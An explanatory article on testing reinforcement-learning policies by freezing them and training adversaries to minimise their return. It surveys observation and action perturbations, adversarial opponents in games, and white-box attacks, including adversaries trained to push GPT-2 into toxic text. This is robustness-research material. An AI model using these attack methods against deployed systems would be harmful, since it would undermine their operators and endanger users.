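# Testing a trained policy's robustness by freezing it and training a new adversary against it

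## What is measured when a policy is frozen and a new adversary is trained against it?

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts it to increase the total reward. A high average score at the end of training is evidence that the program does well under ordinary conditions, but not much evidence of how it would cope with a bad sensor, a shove from the side, or an opponent who has studied its behavior. To estimate how badly it could do, researchers freeze the program so that it stops learning, train a second program solely to lower its score, and report the score the first program still achieves.

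The rule by which a program picks its actions is its policy, which Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, define as a mapping from states to actions. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and its behaviour depends on the numerical parameters that training has set. The environment is everything the policy acts on and responds to, such as the rules of a board game or a physics simulator with a robot's body in it. One run from start to finish is an episode. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, often with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

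R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Dice rolls, noise and the policy's own random choices make the return vary between episodes, so researchers use the expected return, which is the average over infinitely many episodes. An adversary is a second policy that can interfere in the episode.

### What an adversary may touch

Some adversaries change what the policy observes but not the actual state of the environment. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives an example on a small grid with a target square and several traps. Without interference, the agent walks to the target. An adversary that can report a square next to the agent's true position can repeatedly steer the agent into a trap, even though the agent's policy is optimal for the undisturbed grid. For continuous readings such as joint angles, the adversary is usually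 limited to changing each reading by at most some number ε in either direction, as in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026).

Other adversaries alter actions or apply forces. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues let an adversary push on the foot of a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary in *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019) disturbs a car's steering and acceleration. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) lists the same two routes, external forces and changes to the controller's actions. Schott and colleagues point out that a false observation affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision, whereas a push changes the next state whatever the policy decides.

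An adversary can also play as an opponent, with no access to the policy's sensors or motors. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) considers this the realistic case for many systems, since a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot add noise to chosen pixels. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also lists attacks on the reward signal, but these matter little for a frozen policy, which no longer learns from its rewards.

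### The procedure

1. Finish training the policy.
2. Freeze it, so that its parameters no longer change.
3. Fix the adversary class: everything an adversary may observe, what it may alter, and by how much.
4. Train a fresh adversary against the frozen policy by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the policy's reward as its own reward.
5. Repeat step 4 with other random seeds or other algorithms, and keep the adversary that leaves the policy the lowest return.
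6. Run the frozen policy against that adversary on new episodes, with learning switched off on both sides, and report the average return.

Freezing the policy matches deployment practice. Gleave and colleagues note that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. An attacker on a deployed system would therefore also face a fixed policy.

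Much of the outcome depends on step 3. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked the controllers of four-legged walking robots. They excluded attacks such as a push of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram machine, because a fall under that force would not be informative about normal operation. They attacked the robot's estimate of its own orientation, which is often wrong in practice, but not its joint sensors, whose errors are negligible on modern hardware. In one simulated experiment, they allowed pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis, but at first allowed sideways pushes in only one direction. After the robot fell, they retrained it on those pushes and then trained a new adversary that could push to either side. The robot fell again, and the new adversary relied mostly on the sideways direction that had previously been excluded.

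Shi and colleagues also depart from step 4. They penalize the adversary for every moment the robot stays up, because a walking robot's reward mostly reflects how closely it follows the commanded speed, and a robot can follow that speed poorly without falling. They therefore measure resistance to falling rather than the return.

Papers differ in how they carry out step 5. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports results from adversaries trained with ten random seeds. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), which covers games with many agents, obtains three adversaries, each by a different method, allows each 50,000 practice runs, and keeps the most successful. *NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains ten adversaries for each seat of a two-player game.

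Step 6 corrects for luck in choosing the lowest-scoring candidate. Each candidate's score is an average over a finite number of episodes, so the lowest of ten scores tends to be too low. Scoring the chosen candidate on new episodes removes this bias, and a very large sample nearly removes it too. Holeček and Lisý play 100,000 games per candidate, which reduces the standard error to about 0.003 or less when game scores range from −1 to +1.

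### Why the result is a one-sided bound

Write π for the frozen policy and ν for an adversary. The attacked return J(π, ν) is the expected return of π when ν interferes. The worst-case return is the lowest value that any adversary in the class can force:

J*(π) = min over ν in the class of J(π, ν)

Whatever adversary the training produces is a member of the class, and no member can push the return below the minimum. Hence, for every adversary found,

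J(π, ν) ≥ J*(π).

The test bounds the worst-case return from above, so the true worst case is at least as bad as the reported figure, apart from sampling error. The optimisation gap is J(π, ν) − J*(π), where ν is the best adversary found, and its size is unknown in most applications. Zhang and colleagues prove that an optimal adversary exists for a fixed policy, but they acknowledge the gap by putting "optimal" in quotation marks when a neural network has to learn that adversary.

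Researchers sometimes misstate how a trained adversary's result relates to the true worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* presents its learned adversary as representing a policy's worst-case performance, which is true only if there is no gap between that adversary and the strongest possible one. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, define resilience as the smallest number of perturbations that does maximal damage, and call the number their trained adversary needs a loose lower bound on it. For the class of adversaries they fixed, it is an upper bound, because a better adversary might need fewer.

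Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show the whole calculation. Suppose a frozen policy plays rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and a win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Each row below gives the policy's score from each of its moves against one fixed opponent.

| Adversary always plays | From rock (50%) | From paper (30%) | From scissors (20%) | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
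| Rock | 0 | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| Paper | −0.5 | 0 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| Scissors | +0.5 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.2 |

An adversary that mixes its moves produces a weighted average of the three attacked returns, so no mixture can do better than always playing paper, and the worst-case return is −0.3. Suppose the adversary's training went badly and it learned only to play rock. The measured return is then +0.1 per game, so the policy seems to come out ahead even under attack. The optimisation gap, the difference between the measured and worst-case returns, is 0.4. Playing a million more games against the rock player would make the +0.1 estimate more precise but would not narrow the gap, which only a better adversary can do.

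*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) presents Solly, an agent for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit occurs across everyone's hidden hands. In a reduced two-player version, Solly won $19 per 100 hands from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and $9 from OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It lost $4 to elite human players, though over only 100 hands and with a standard error of $10, and $12 to an adversary trained specifically against it. All four figures estimate attacked returns for the same agent. The lowest gives the tightest bound on its worst-case return, about −$12 or worse, whereas the language-model results alone would have suggested that Solly was comfortably profitable.

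### The same fact in the language of games

Game researchers usually report the opponent's gain, which turns the inequality around. For them the best response to a policy is the opponent strategy that does best against it, and paper is the best response in the example above. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, give the standard definitions for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's winnings are the other's losses. Each seat has a game value v*, the expected return that an optimal player in that seat can guarantee. If b(π) is the best response to π, the shortfall in seat i is

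δᵢ = vᵢ* − vᵢ(πᵢ, b(πᵢ)).

The sum δ₁ + δ₂ is called NashConv, and exploitability is half of it, the average over the two seats. Because v₁* = −v₂*, the game values cancel in the sum, so NashConv equals the total that the two best responses win. Computing it doesn't require solving the game, but finding an exact best response still requires traversing the entire game tree. This is infeasible for no-limit Texas hold'em, which has roughly 10¹⁶⁰ decision points.

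Rock-paper-scissors has a game value of 0, and paper wins 0.3 per game against the example policy from either seat, so the policy has a NashConv of 0.6 and an exploitability of 0.3. An adversary weaker than the best response makes the policy look less exploitable than it is. A learned adversary therefore gives a lower bound on exploitability, and changing the sign of that bound gives the upper bound on worst-case return. Lisý and Bowling (2016) explain in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* that an opponent who plays by the rules of poker can never win more in expectation than the worst-case opponent.

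Researchers keep the strongest adversary instead of averaging over all of them because both methods give lower bounds, and the higher bound is closer to the true value. For a set of Battleship policies trained with one standard algorithm, Holeček and Lisý report an estimated NashConv of 1.022 with the strongest of ten adversaries per seat and 0.831 with the average over the ten.

### Two quantities called "budget"

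The word "budget" can refer to limits on what the adversary may do or to the effort spent training it. Andam and colleagues use "attack budget" for the perturbation size ε, the distance by which the adversary may shift an observation. Behzadan and Hsu's "adversarial budget" covers how many features and how many observations the adversary may alter, and how often. When Holeček and Lisý call their result a budgeted lower bound, they are referring to the training budget for each adversary, 3,000 gradient steps.

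A larger perturbation size makes the test harder by allowing more adversaries, so the worst-case return J* falls or stays the same. A larger training budget doesn't change J*, but it gives the search a better chance of getting near it. In the 2019 driving experiments, the baseline policy started with a high reward and no collisions, then did rapidly worse as the adversary trained. The policy had not changed, and its early scores were good because the adversary had barely learned anything. A robustness figure therefore needs to be reported with both the perturbation size and the training budget. Holeček and Lisý warn that their results are comparable only with those obtained at the same training budget.

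### Where the test came from

In December 2016 Lisý and Bowling tested leading poker programs against an opponent that looked one action ahead with a hand-written rule, and found every program more exploitable than one that folded every hand. Two months later Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, attacked trained Atari players by altering the screen image. Changes of 0.001 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 often cut the return by half or more. Their method computed each change from the network's gradients, one frame at a time, and did not learn from how the game went on. In March 2017 Pinto and colleagues trained an adversary by reinforcement learning while holding the policy constant, as one of several checks on a new training method. Such adversaries became the main subject of two studies in 2019. Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against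 fixed simulated humanoids, and Behzadan and Hsu set out the test as a numbered benchmark procedure and tried it on balancing a pole on a cart. With about five perturbations per episode, their adversary cut the return by 462.5 of a possible 500 points for a policy trained by deep Q-learning and by 224 for one trained by A2C, another common algorithm. In 2020 Timbers and colleagues combined this approach with the earlier poker test by replacing the hand-written rule with an opponent that learns, and applied the new test to chess and Go.

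## How does freezing the policy turn the search for its worst case into a learning problem?

Reinforcement learning works best in an environment that responds to each action by fixed rules. A second learner breaks that condition because its responses change as it trains. A frozen policy always gives the same action probabilities for the same observation, so an adversary can treat it as part of the environment. Any algorithm that can train a policy can therefore also train an adversary.

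### Merging the policy with its environment

The formal argument uses the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a task in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step and the probabilities p(s'|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s'. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so a player who can see the state needs no memory to play optimally.

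Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, applied this model to adversaries that alter observations. In state s the adversary reports a false state ŝ from a set B(s) of permitted reports. The policy π sees only ŝ and picks action a with probability π(a|ŝ). The environment then moves on from the true state s. From the adversary's side, the report ŝ is an action, and the policy's choice is a random step on the way to the next state. Averaging over that step gives the probability that a report leads to each next state:

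p̂(s'|s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s, a)

With π frozen, everything on the right is constant, so p̂ defines a new MDP with the old states and with reports as its actions. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. Several of the policy's actions may lead to the same next state, so the expected reward for a transition weights each action by its share in producing that transition:

R̂(s, ŝ, s') = − Σₐ π(a|ŝ) p(s'|s, a) R(s, a, s') / p̂(s'|s, ŝ)

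A report outside B(s) is penalized so heavily that an optimal adversary never makes one. Maximizing total reward in this merged process minimizes π's return, so an optimal policy for the process is the strongest adversary against π.

The standard theory of MDPs then applies. The strongest adversary needs neither memory nor randomness, and it forces the lowest return from every starting state at once. Writing V(s) for the worst-case return from state s,

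V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ' p(s'|s, a) [R(s, a, s') + γV(s')]

A computer can start from any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In a small environment with known probabilities, this gives the worst-case return to any desired precision, leaving practically no optimisation gap.

An example from the 2020 paper has three states and two actions. Action 2 earns a point in state 1, and action 1 earns a point in states 2 and 3. The best undisturbed policy earns a point at every step, for a return of 100 at a discount factor of 0.99. An adversary that can report any state to this policy reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise. The policy then always takes the action that earns no point, and its return falls to 0. A policy that chooses between the two actions with equal probability in every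 state has an expected return of 50 with or without the adversary, because its choices do not depend on what it observes.

The same substitution works for an opponent in a game. The opponent's moves become the actions of the merged process, and the frozen policy's replies become part of the transition probabilities. Gleave and colleagues point out that these probabilities depend on π, so even an attacker who knows the rules of the game has to learn them by playing. McMahan and colleagues cover other kinds of interference by splitting each time step into four moments, at which the adversary may alter the state, the observation, the action and the reward. The discount factor per moment becomes γ^(1/4), so that a full step still discounts by γ. The merged process is only polynomially larger than the original environment and policy, so standard planning algorithms find an optimal attack in polynomial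 time.

### The training loop, and an agent that fails without a neural network

Exact calculation needs a list of all states and their transition probabilities, which nobody has for a walking robot. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues replaced the calculation with trial and error. Their loop repeats these steps:

1. The adversary's neural network reads the true state s and outputs a shift Δ.
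2. The program adds Δ to s and clips the result to the permitted range, which gives the false observation ŝ.
3. The frozen policy receives ŝ and picks an action.
4. The environment returns a reward r and the next state s'.
5. The program stores s, Δ, −r and s' as one piece of the adversary's experience.

After each batch, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm (they used proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the adversary's network. The clipping serves the same purpose as the large penalty in the proof. No step uses the policy's weights or gradients, so the tester only needs to be able to run the policy.

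The agent on that paper's grid of traps looks up the best action for each square in a table instead of using a neural network. Zhang and colleagues computed the table with policy iteration, an exact method. Reaching the target earns +1 and ends the episode, and entering a trap earns −1. The paper gives the agent's reward under attack as minus infinity, which is the undiscounted sum over endless visits to a trap. With the paper's discount factor of 0.9, the discounted return could not fall below −10.

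This example separates two weaknesses that tests of neural networks usually mix together. Many attacks on Atari-playing agents work because a tiny change to the image makes the network misread something, such as the position of the ball. The grid agent reads every report exactly as given and still fails, because the best action for one square can be disastrous on a neighboring square. A more accurate or smoother network would not remove that weakness.

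### Why the opposite problem is harder

If the adversary is fixed and the policy learns, the policy's task is a partially observable MDP, because the adversary sees the true state but the policy sees only the report, and several true states may produce the same report. The best action then generally depends on earlier observations and actions as well as the current observation. Zhang and colleagues used SARSOP, a program that solves such problems, on the grid and obtained a controller with eight internal memory states that earned a nearly perfect reward against the same adversary. Such solvers work only in environments far smaller than those of deep reinforcement learning, so for simulated robots the researchers approximated the solution by giving the policy an LSTM, a neural network with a memory of earlier inputs.

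The difficulty comes from the false observations. A policy still observes the true state when it faces a fixed source of pushes, or a fixed opponent in a game where both sides see everything, so its problem is an ordinary MDP.

Designing a policy against an adversary that will respond optimally is even harder. In the three-state example, always choosing action 1 guarantees 100 from states 2 and 3 but nothing from state 1, while flipping a coin guarantees 50 from all three. No memoryless policy is best from every start. McMahan and colleagues show that when the adversary can alter observations, finding even an approximately optimal defense is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. The frozen-policy test only requires finding the best attack on one given policy, which is much easier.

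### Policies that do not merge cleanly

The proof assumes that the policy's action probabilities depend only on its current observation. A policy with an LSTM can act differently on the same observation at different times, so what is likely to happen next depends on both the true state and the LSTM's memory. An adversary that can observe this memory still faces an MDP, though a larger one, while an adversary that cannot may need a memory of its own. In three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues studied, the attacked policies were LSTMs, yet the merged process in their paper includes only the game state. The attacks they found are still valid, but a learner that treats the game state as complete may miss the strongest adversary.

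Hidden cards cause a similar problem in poker, where the adversary does not see the frozen policy's hand. A best response still exists, but it has to act on its own cards and the betting so far, weighting each hand the policy might hold by how likely the policy would have been to bet as it did with that hand. Letting the adversary see the cards would restore the simple MDP, but it would also enlarge the adversary class, and the policy's resulting return may be far below anything a rule-abiding opponent could force. The polynomial-time result of McMahan and colleagues assumes an adversary that sees the true state, so it does not apply to poker.

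Strong Go programs search through possible continuations before each move. Such a program can be treated as part of the environment if its search depends only on the current position and fresh random numbers. If it keeps its search tree from one move to the next, the tree acts as a memory, and if it searches for a fixed number of seconds, its play also depends on the speed of the machine. Even without these complications, each move the program plays in training requires a full search. Attacks on Go programs have therefore used an adversary that also searches, using a model of the frozen program to predict the program's replies.

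A policy that keeps learning during use departs furthest from the assumption. Its responses in the thousandth episode depend on the previous 999, so the state of the merged process would have to include all its parameters and the workings of its learning algorithm. The attacker's aim also changes. In *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an attacker with no prior knowledge first explores the environment to find the agent behavior that would benefit it most, then manipulates the agents until they learn that behavior.

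### What the adversary may know

Researchers sort adversaries by their access to the policy. Huang and colleagues distinguished white-box attackers, who have the policy network, from black-box attackers, who do not. Gleave and colleagues gave their adversaries unlimited black-box access, so the adversaries could play against the policy any number of times but could not see its weights or internal activations.

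"Grey-box" has no settled meaning. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* uses it for an attacker who knows which behavior to induce but has no inside knowledge of the agents. Other attackers also fall between white-box and black-box but aren't called grey-box. *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "black-box" attacker that records the scores the policy assigns to each possible action, which reveal much more than the chosen action would, and uses them for imitation learning. A list of what the adversary can read is therefore more useful than these labels.

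In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) measured how much an adversary gains from extra access to its target. They trained 20 target policies to play simulated eleven-a-side football, then trained four kinds of adversary against each. The control saw only the pitch. Of the other three kinds, one also saw the target's action probabilities and the target's estimate of how well it was doing, one also saw the activations in the target's final layer, and one saw all of these. The adversaries that saw the activations did as well after 5 million time steps as the control did after 50 million, and they performed better at the end of training.

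The football policies computed their activations from the last four frames, which the adversary could also see, so an ideal black-box learner could have worked out everything the white-box adversaries read. The white-box adversaries' advantage therefore came from getting closer to the same worst-case return, not from a larger adversary class. In poker, the same access would reveal hidden cards and so change the worst-case return itself.

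Casper and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They trained adversaries to make it produce toxic text by altering its internal activations. Adversaries that could also read the activations learned faster than the "black-box" controls, which could only alter them, but the two groups performed about equally after 150,000 steps. Even the controls had more access than most outside attackers, who could not alter a model's activations. Casper and colleagues argue that developers should use the full access they normally have to their own models when testing them, and that outside auditors may need the same access.

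### Searching over actions instead of observations

White-box access also allows the work of the attack to be divided differently. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls the learned adversary from Zhang and colleagues (2021) SA-RL. This adversary has to produce a complete false observation at every step. For an Atari game, the observation is an image with thousands of pixels, and the adversary must learn by trial and error which changes do harm. But the image affects the game only through the action it causes, and an Atari player has at most 18 actions.

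Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, gives the two parts of the job to two components. The director is a reinforcement learner that looks at the true state and names the action â it wants the policy to take. The actor does no learning of its own. It uses the policy's gradients to search the permitted observations for the one that favors â most strongly over every other action:

g(â, s) = argmax over ŝ in B(s) of [π(â|ŝ) − max over a ≠ â of π(a|ŝ)]

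The policy acts on that observation, and the director receives the negative of the policy's reward. If no permitted observation causes the requested action, the actor returns the one that produces the closest action, and the director learns from the outcome how useful the request was. For robots with continuous motor commands, Andam and colleagues describe the actor's task as minimizing the squared distance between the policy's command and the director's.

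Unlike earlier gradient attacks, the director accounts for later steps. An attack that only discourages the best action at each step can leave an agent wandering unharmed, whereas the director can allow a move that is harmless now because it brings the agent closer to a state where it will fail.

For policies that choose their actions at random, the director picks a direction in which to shift the action probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the perturbation size allows. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one of the worst behaviors the attack can produce lies where no permitted observation could push the probabilities further in the same direction, so the director doesn't need to choose a distance. The same isn't guaranteed for the observations themselves, since the most harmful image may lie well inside the permitted range.

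They also prove that no adversary in the class is stronger than an optimal director paired with an actor that solves its own problem exactly. Real actors solve that problem approximately, with gradient steps, so a poor actor can make the attack weaker than the strongest one even when the director is optimal. PA-AD does not replace SA-RL everywhere because, unlike SA-RL, it needs the policy's network, and its main advantage is in tasks where the observation contains far more numbers than the action.

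### How large a perturbation to allow

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues limits reports to B(s) because the problem can become trivial if an adversary may report anything. The usual limit on each reading, ε, has no natural value. For simulated robots, that paper and its 2021 successor put all readings on a common scale and use values between 0.05 and 0.2 in most tasks. The same ε then applies to every sensor, however accurate the real one would be. Sun and colleagues attack one player of the Atari game Pong with an ε of 0.0002 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. This change is about a twentieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, too small for a real screen to display. We can learn a good deal about the network from such a result, but very little about what could go wrong with a camera.

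The harm also depends on how much the policy's behavior varies within the permitted range. Zhang and colleagues prove that the strongest adversary can lower the return by at most c·D, where D is the largest change in action probabilities that a permitted report can cause, measured from 0 to 1, and

c = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, c is 19,802, but the return cannot exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if D stays below about 0.005. For most policies, a tester can use the bound to understand why steady behavior helps, but not to estimate how much return is at risk.

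At the other extreme, an adversary may be so strong that no policy could succeed against it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a narrow bridge. An agent in open country can recover from badly corrupted observations, but if the adversary destroys all information while the agent is on the bridge, crossing becomes almost impossible, even after unlimited training. A low return under attack would then be due more to what the test allows the adversary to do than to faults in the policy.

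The remedy is to limit the damage to the task instead of fixing the perturbation size ε. For a given state and action, take the best return achievable without interference and the best return achievable against the strongest adversary. An attack is α-reward-preserving if some policy adapted to it can still achieve the lower return plus a fraction α of the difference. If the two returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.6, that policy must be able to achieve at least 68. The perturbation can therefore be large on open ground but must shrink at the bridge.

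Nobody knows the best achievable returns in a large task, so the practical version uses the returns of a reference policy instead. A learned estimator predicts the return at 40 candidate perturbation sizes, and the method selects the largest size predicted to meet the condition. With a fixed policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, Schott and colleagues found that lower values of α led to larger perturbations and lower returns, as intended. But the reference in that experiment was the policy under attack, so the method was choosing perturbations to preserve a set share of that policy's own return. The result is therefore unsuitable as a robustness score. A fair test would need a separate and preferably stronger reference policy. Schott and colleagues designed the method mainly for training, where it keeps the adversary from overwhelming the learner.

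### What freezing leaves out

Developers who find a successful attack can retrain the policy against it. Gleave and colleagues did this with a simulated humanoid that has to run past a blocker. Retraining cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. They then froze the retrained policy and trained a new adversary against it, which won at least as often as the first had against the original policy. The first adversary had made the runner fall without touching it, while the new one lay on the ground and tripped it. The first test's win rate didn't measure the retrained policy's resistance to the old attack or its worst case, so each retrained version needs its own test.

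The test adversary also trains under easier conditions than many real attackers face. Gleave and colleagues' adversaries practiced for 20 million time steps against a target that never changed in response to losing. The operator of an online service could limit queries, notice a run of strange defeats or replace the policy before an attacker finished training. Casper and colleagues therefore include the amount of practice an attacker needs in their attack model. These obstacles can prevent an attacker from finding a damaging strategy, but they do not raise the frozen policy's worst-case return. They also offer little protection once an attacker can practice privately on a copy of the policy.

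## Why not test against the adversary used in training?

A policy has often faced adversaries before researchers freeze it. In self-play it plays against other learning players or their earlier versions, and in robust training an adversary pushes it or alters its actions while it learns. A score against one of these adversaries takes no extra work to get and, like any return under attack, is a valid upper bound on the worst-case return. But training raises the policy's score against these particular opponents, and it can do that without making the policy any harder for others to beat.

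### How a policy fits itself to one adversary

For example, suppose the rock-paper-scissors policy from earlier is trained further against an opponent that always plays rock. It learns to play paper every time, which raises its score against that opponent from +0.1 to the maximum of +1. But its worst-case return falls from −0.3 to −1, because an opponent that plays scissors now wins every game.

Letting the adversary learn as well doesn't necessarily help. The adversary would switch to scissors, the policy to rock, and the adversary to paper, and they could repeat this cycle indefinitely. The score at the end of training would depend mostly on which one adapted last.

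*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary supplies a side wind. If the wind in a given state always comes from the north, the robot learns to brace against it. The adversary could also produce a south wind of the same strength, but the robot has no practice with one. The robot may even keep bracing in still air and become unstable. Making the adversary random hardly helps, because standard adversaries draw each push from a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot can still counteract the push. If it is wide, the gusts average out and the robot learns to expect that. Neither adversary prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction.

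Robust training aims to find the policy π with the highest worst-case return, max over π of min over ν of J(π, ν). The inner minimum is the return against the strongest adversary ν for the current policy. An adversary used in training has learned against a series of earlier policies, and each policy update makes what it learned slightly more out of date.

A policy's return against the adversary it trained with is hard to interpret. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that the return may be high only because the adversary is weak, or low only because the policy is weak. They therefore chose their training settings by testing policies on robots with altered mass and friction.

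A policy can also overfit to a perturbation size. Schott and colleagues, in their work on reward-preserving attacks, fine-tuned agents against a gradient attack with a constant perturbation size. Each agent became robust at that size, but its robustness transferred poorly to much smaller or larger perturbations. Varying the size at random during training made agents robust to a wider range of sizes, but they still did worse than the best agents trained with reward-preserving attacks.

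### Opponents that win without standing up

A policy trained against many different opponents should be harder to beat. Gleave and colleagues attacked such policies in 2019. Other researchers had trained the policies in pairs by self-play, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for between 680 million and 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues froze the released policies and trained new opponents against them for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the policies' own training. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

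The experiments used four games in a physics simulator. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout between two humanoid robots. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants are wrestling matches, the second between four-legged robots. Each player observes its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or tie. Gleave and colleagues trained five adversaries per policy, kept the best and reported results over 1,000 games.

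In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker from the runner's self-play training won 47% of games, and the new adversary won 86%. The new adversary dropped to the ground in a contorted position and stayed there, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the adversary from the runner. They replaced the runner's reading of the adversary's position with a fixed, typical starting position and left everything else unchanged.

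| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocker from self-play training | 47% | 78% |
| New adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse when it couldn't see a normal blocker, as one would expect, but it won 99% of games when it couldn't see the adversary. The adversary had no real ability to block. It won when the runner could see it because its posture produced observations that the runner's network responded to badly.

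The table also shows that these players cannot be ranked from best to worst. The adversary beats the runner, the runner that cannot see beats the adversary, and the normal blocker beats the runner that cannot see. Gleave and colleagues therefore warn against training methods that assume such a ranking, as self-play does. A policy can keep improving against increasingly strong opponents and still lose to one that can barely move.

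The adversary's advantage came from training against this particular policy, not just from behaving strangely. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in the sumo games, even though random opponents produced network activations almost as unusual as those the adversary produced. The evidence is less clear in Kick and Defend, where random and limp opponents won 30% to 50% of games.

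The new adversaries sometimes did worse than the old opponents. A sumo wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary in Sumo Humans learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One policy fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two policies. The best existing opponents won more, so they gave the tighter bound on the worst case. Adversaries did poorly in Sumo Ants. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a policy is easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what the policy observes. A humanoid opponent contributes 24 joint readings, and an ant contributes 15. But switching from humanoids to ants changes the whole body as well as the number of readings, and a four-legged robot may be harder to topple.

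### Retraining against the winner

Gleave and colleagues retrained one runner against only this adversary, and another against either the adversary or the normal blocker, chosen at random for each game. Both learned to resist the adversary, but the first runner lost its ability to get past the normal blocker. The second kept more of that ability, though the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%.

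Both runners would have passed a test against the known adversary, but each then lost to a new adversary that tripped it. The new adversaries also beat the original runner, so it probably already had the tripping weakness, and the first search had found a different one. The same has since happened in Go, where new adversaries beat versions of programs that had trained against known attacks.

The retraining did help, since the new adversaries could no longer win without physical contact. Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason to try the defense on a larger scale, with a growing pool of opponents and long practice against each.

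### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Reusing an adversary from another training run takes less compute than training a new one. Vinitsky and colleagues tested policies for simulated robots this way. During training, an adversary added commands to the policy's motor commands, up to a quarter of the policy's maximum. The researchers repeated the training with different random seeds, then ran each policy against the adversaries from every run, with 20 trials per pairing.

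Policies trained with a single adversary earned high returns against that adversary but very poor returns against adversaries from any other run. All the adversaries had the same powers and differed only in the random seed, so any of them was a fair test of any policy. A researcher who looked only at the returns at the end of training would have seen only the high returns.

Other policies trained with three adversaries, one drawn at random for each episode. Their returns held up against adversaries from other runs, but this swap test is too weak to establish Vinitsky and colleagues' conclusion that the policies are robust to new adversaries. A borrowed adversary has never trained against the policy it now faces, so even if it does no damage, a fresh adversary trained against that policy might. Any damage it does still reveals a real weakness. The test also averaged each policy's results over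 the three borrowed adversaries instead of taking the worst. And because total training was held fixed, each of the three had only about a third as much as a single adversary would have had.

Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their three adversaries may simply have been weaker. They answer with a second experiment, in which they changed the friction of different body parts and the floor instead of sending in an adversary. These are the average returns over eight such changes that they had kept out of all earlier tuning:

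| Robot | Trained with no adversary | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

For the hopper, training with three adversaries was clearly better than training with one. The gain came from five of the eight friction settings, where the return rose from about 1,170 to about 2,190. In the other three, all the versions in the table scored between 490 and 610. On the settings used for tuning, which varied mass and friction together, training with one adversary gave the hopper a slightly lower return than training with none (1,094 against 1,182), while training with three gave 2,039. The benefit was smaller for the half-cheetah and negligible for the ant. The hopper's results peaked at around three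 adversaries.

These returns make it less likely that the three-adversary hoppers passed the swap test only because their opponents were weak. But they aren't worst-case returns, since nobody chose the friction settings to do the most harm, and many of the changes have effects that the adversary could not have produced through the motors. Finding the worst-case return would require training a new adversary against each frozen policy.

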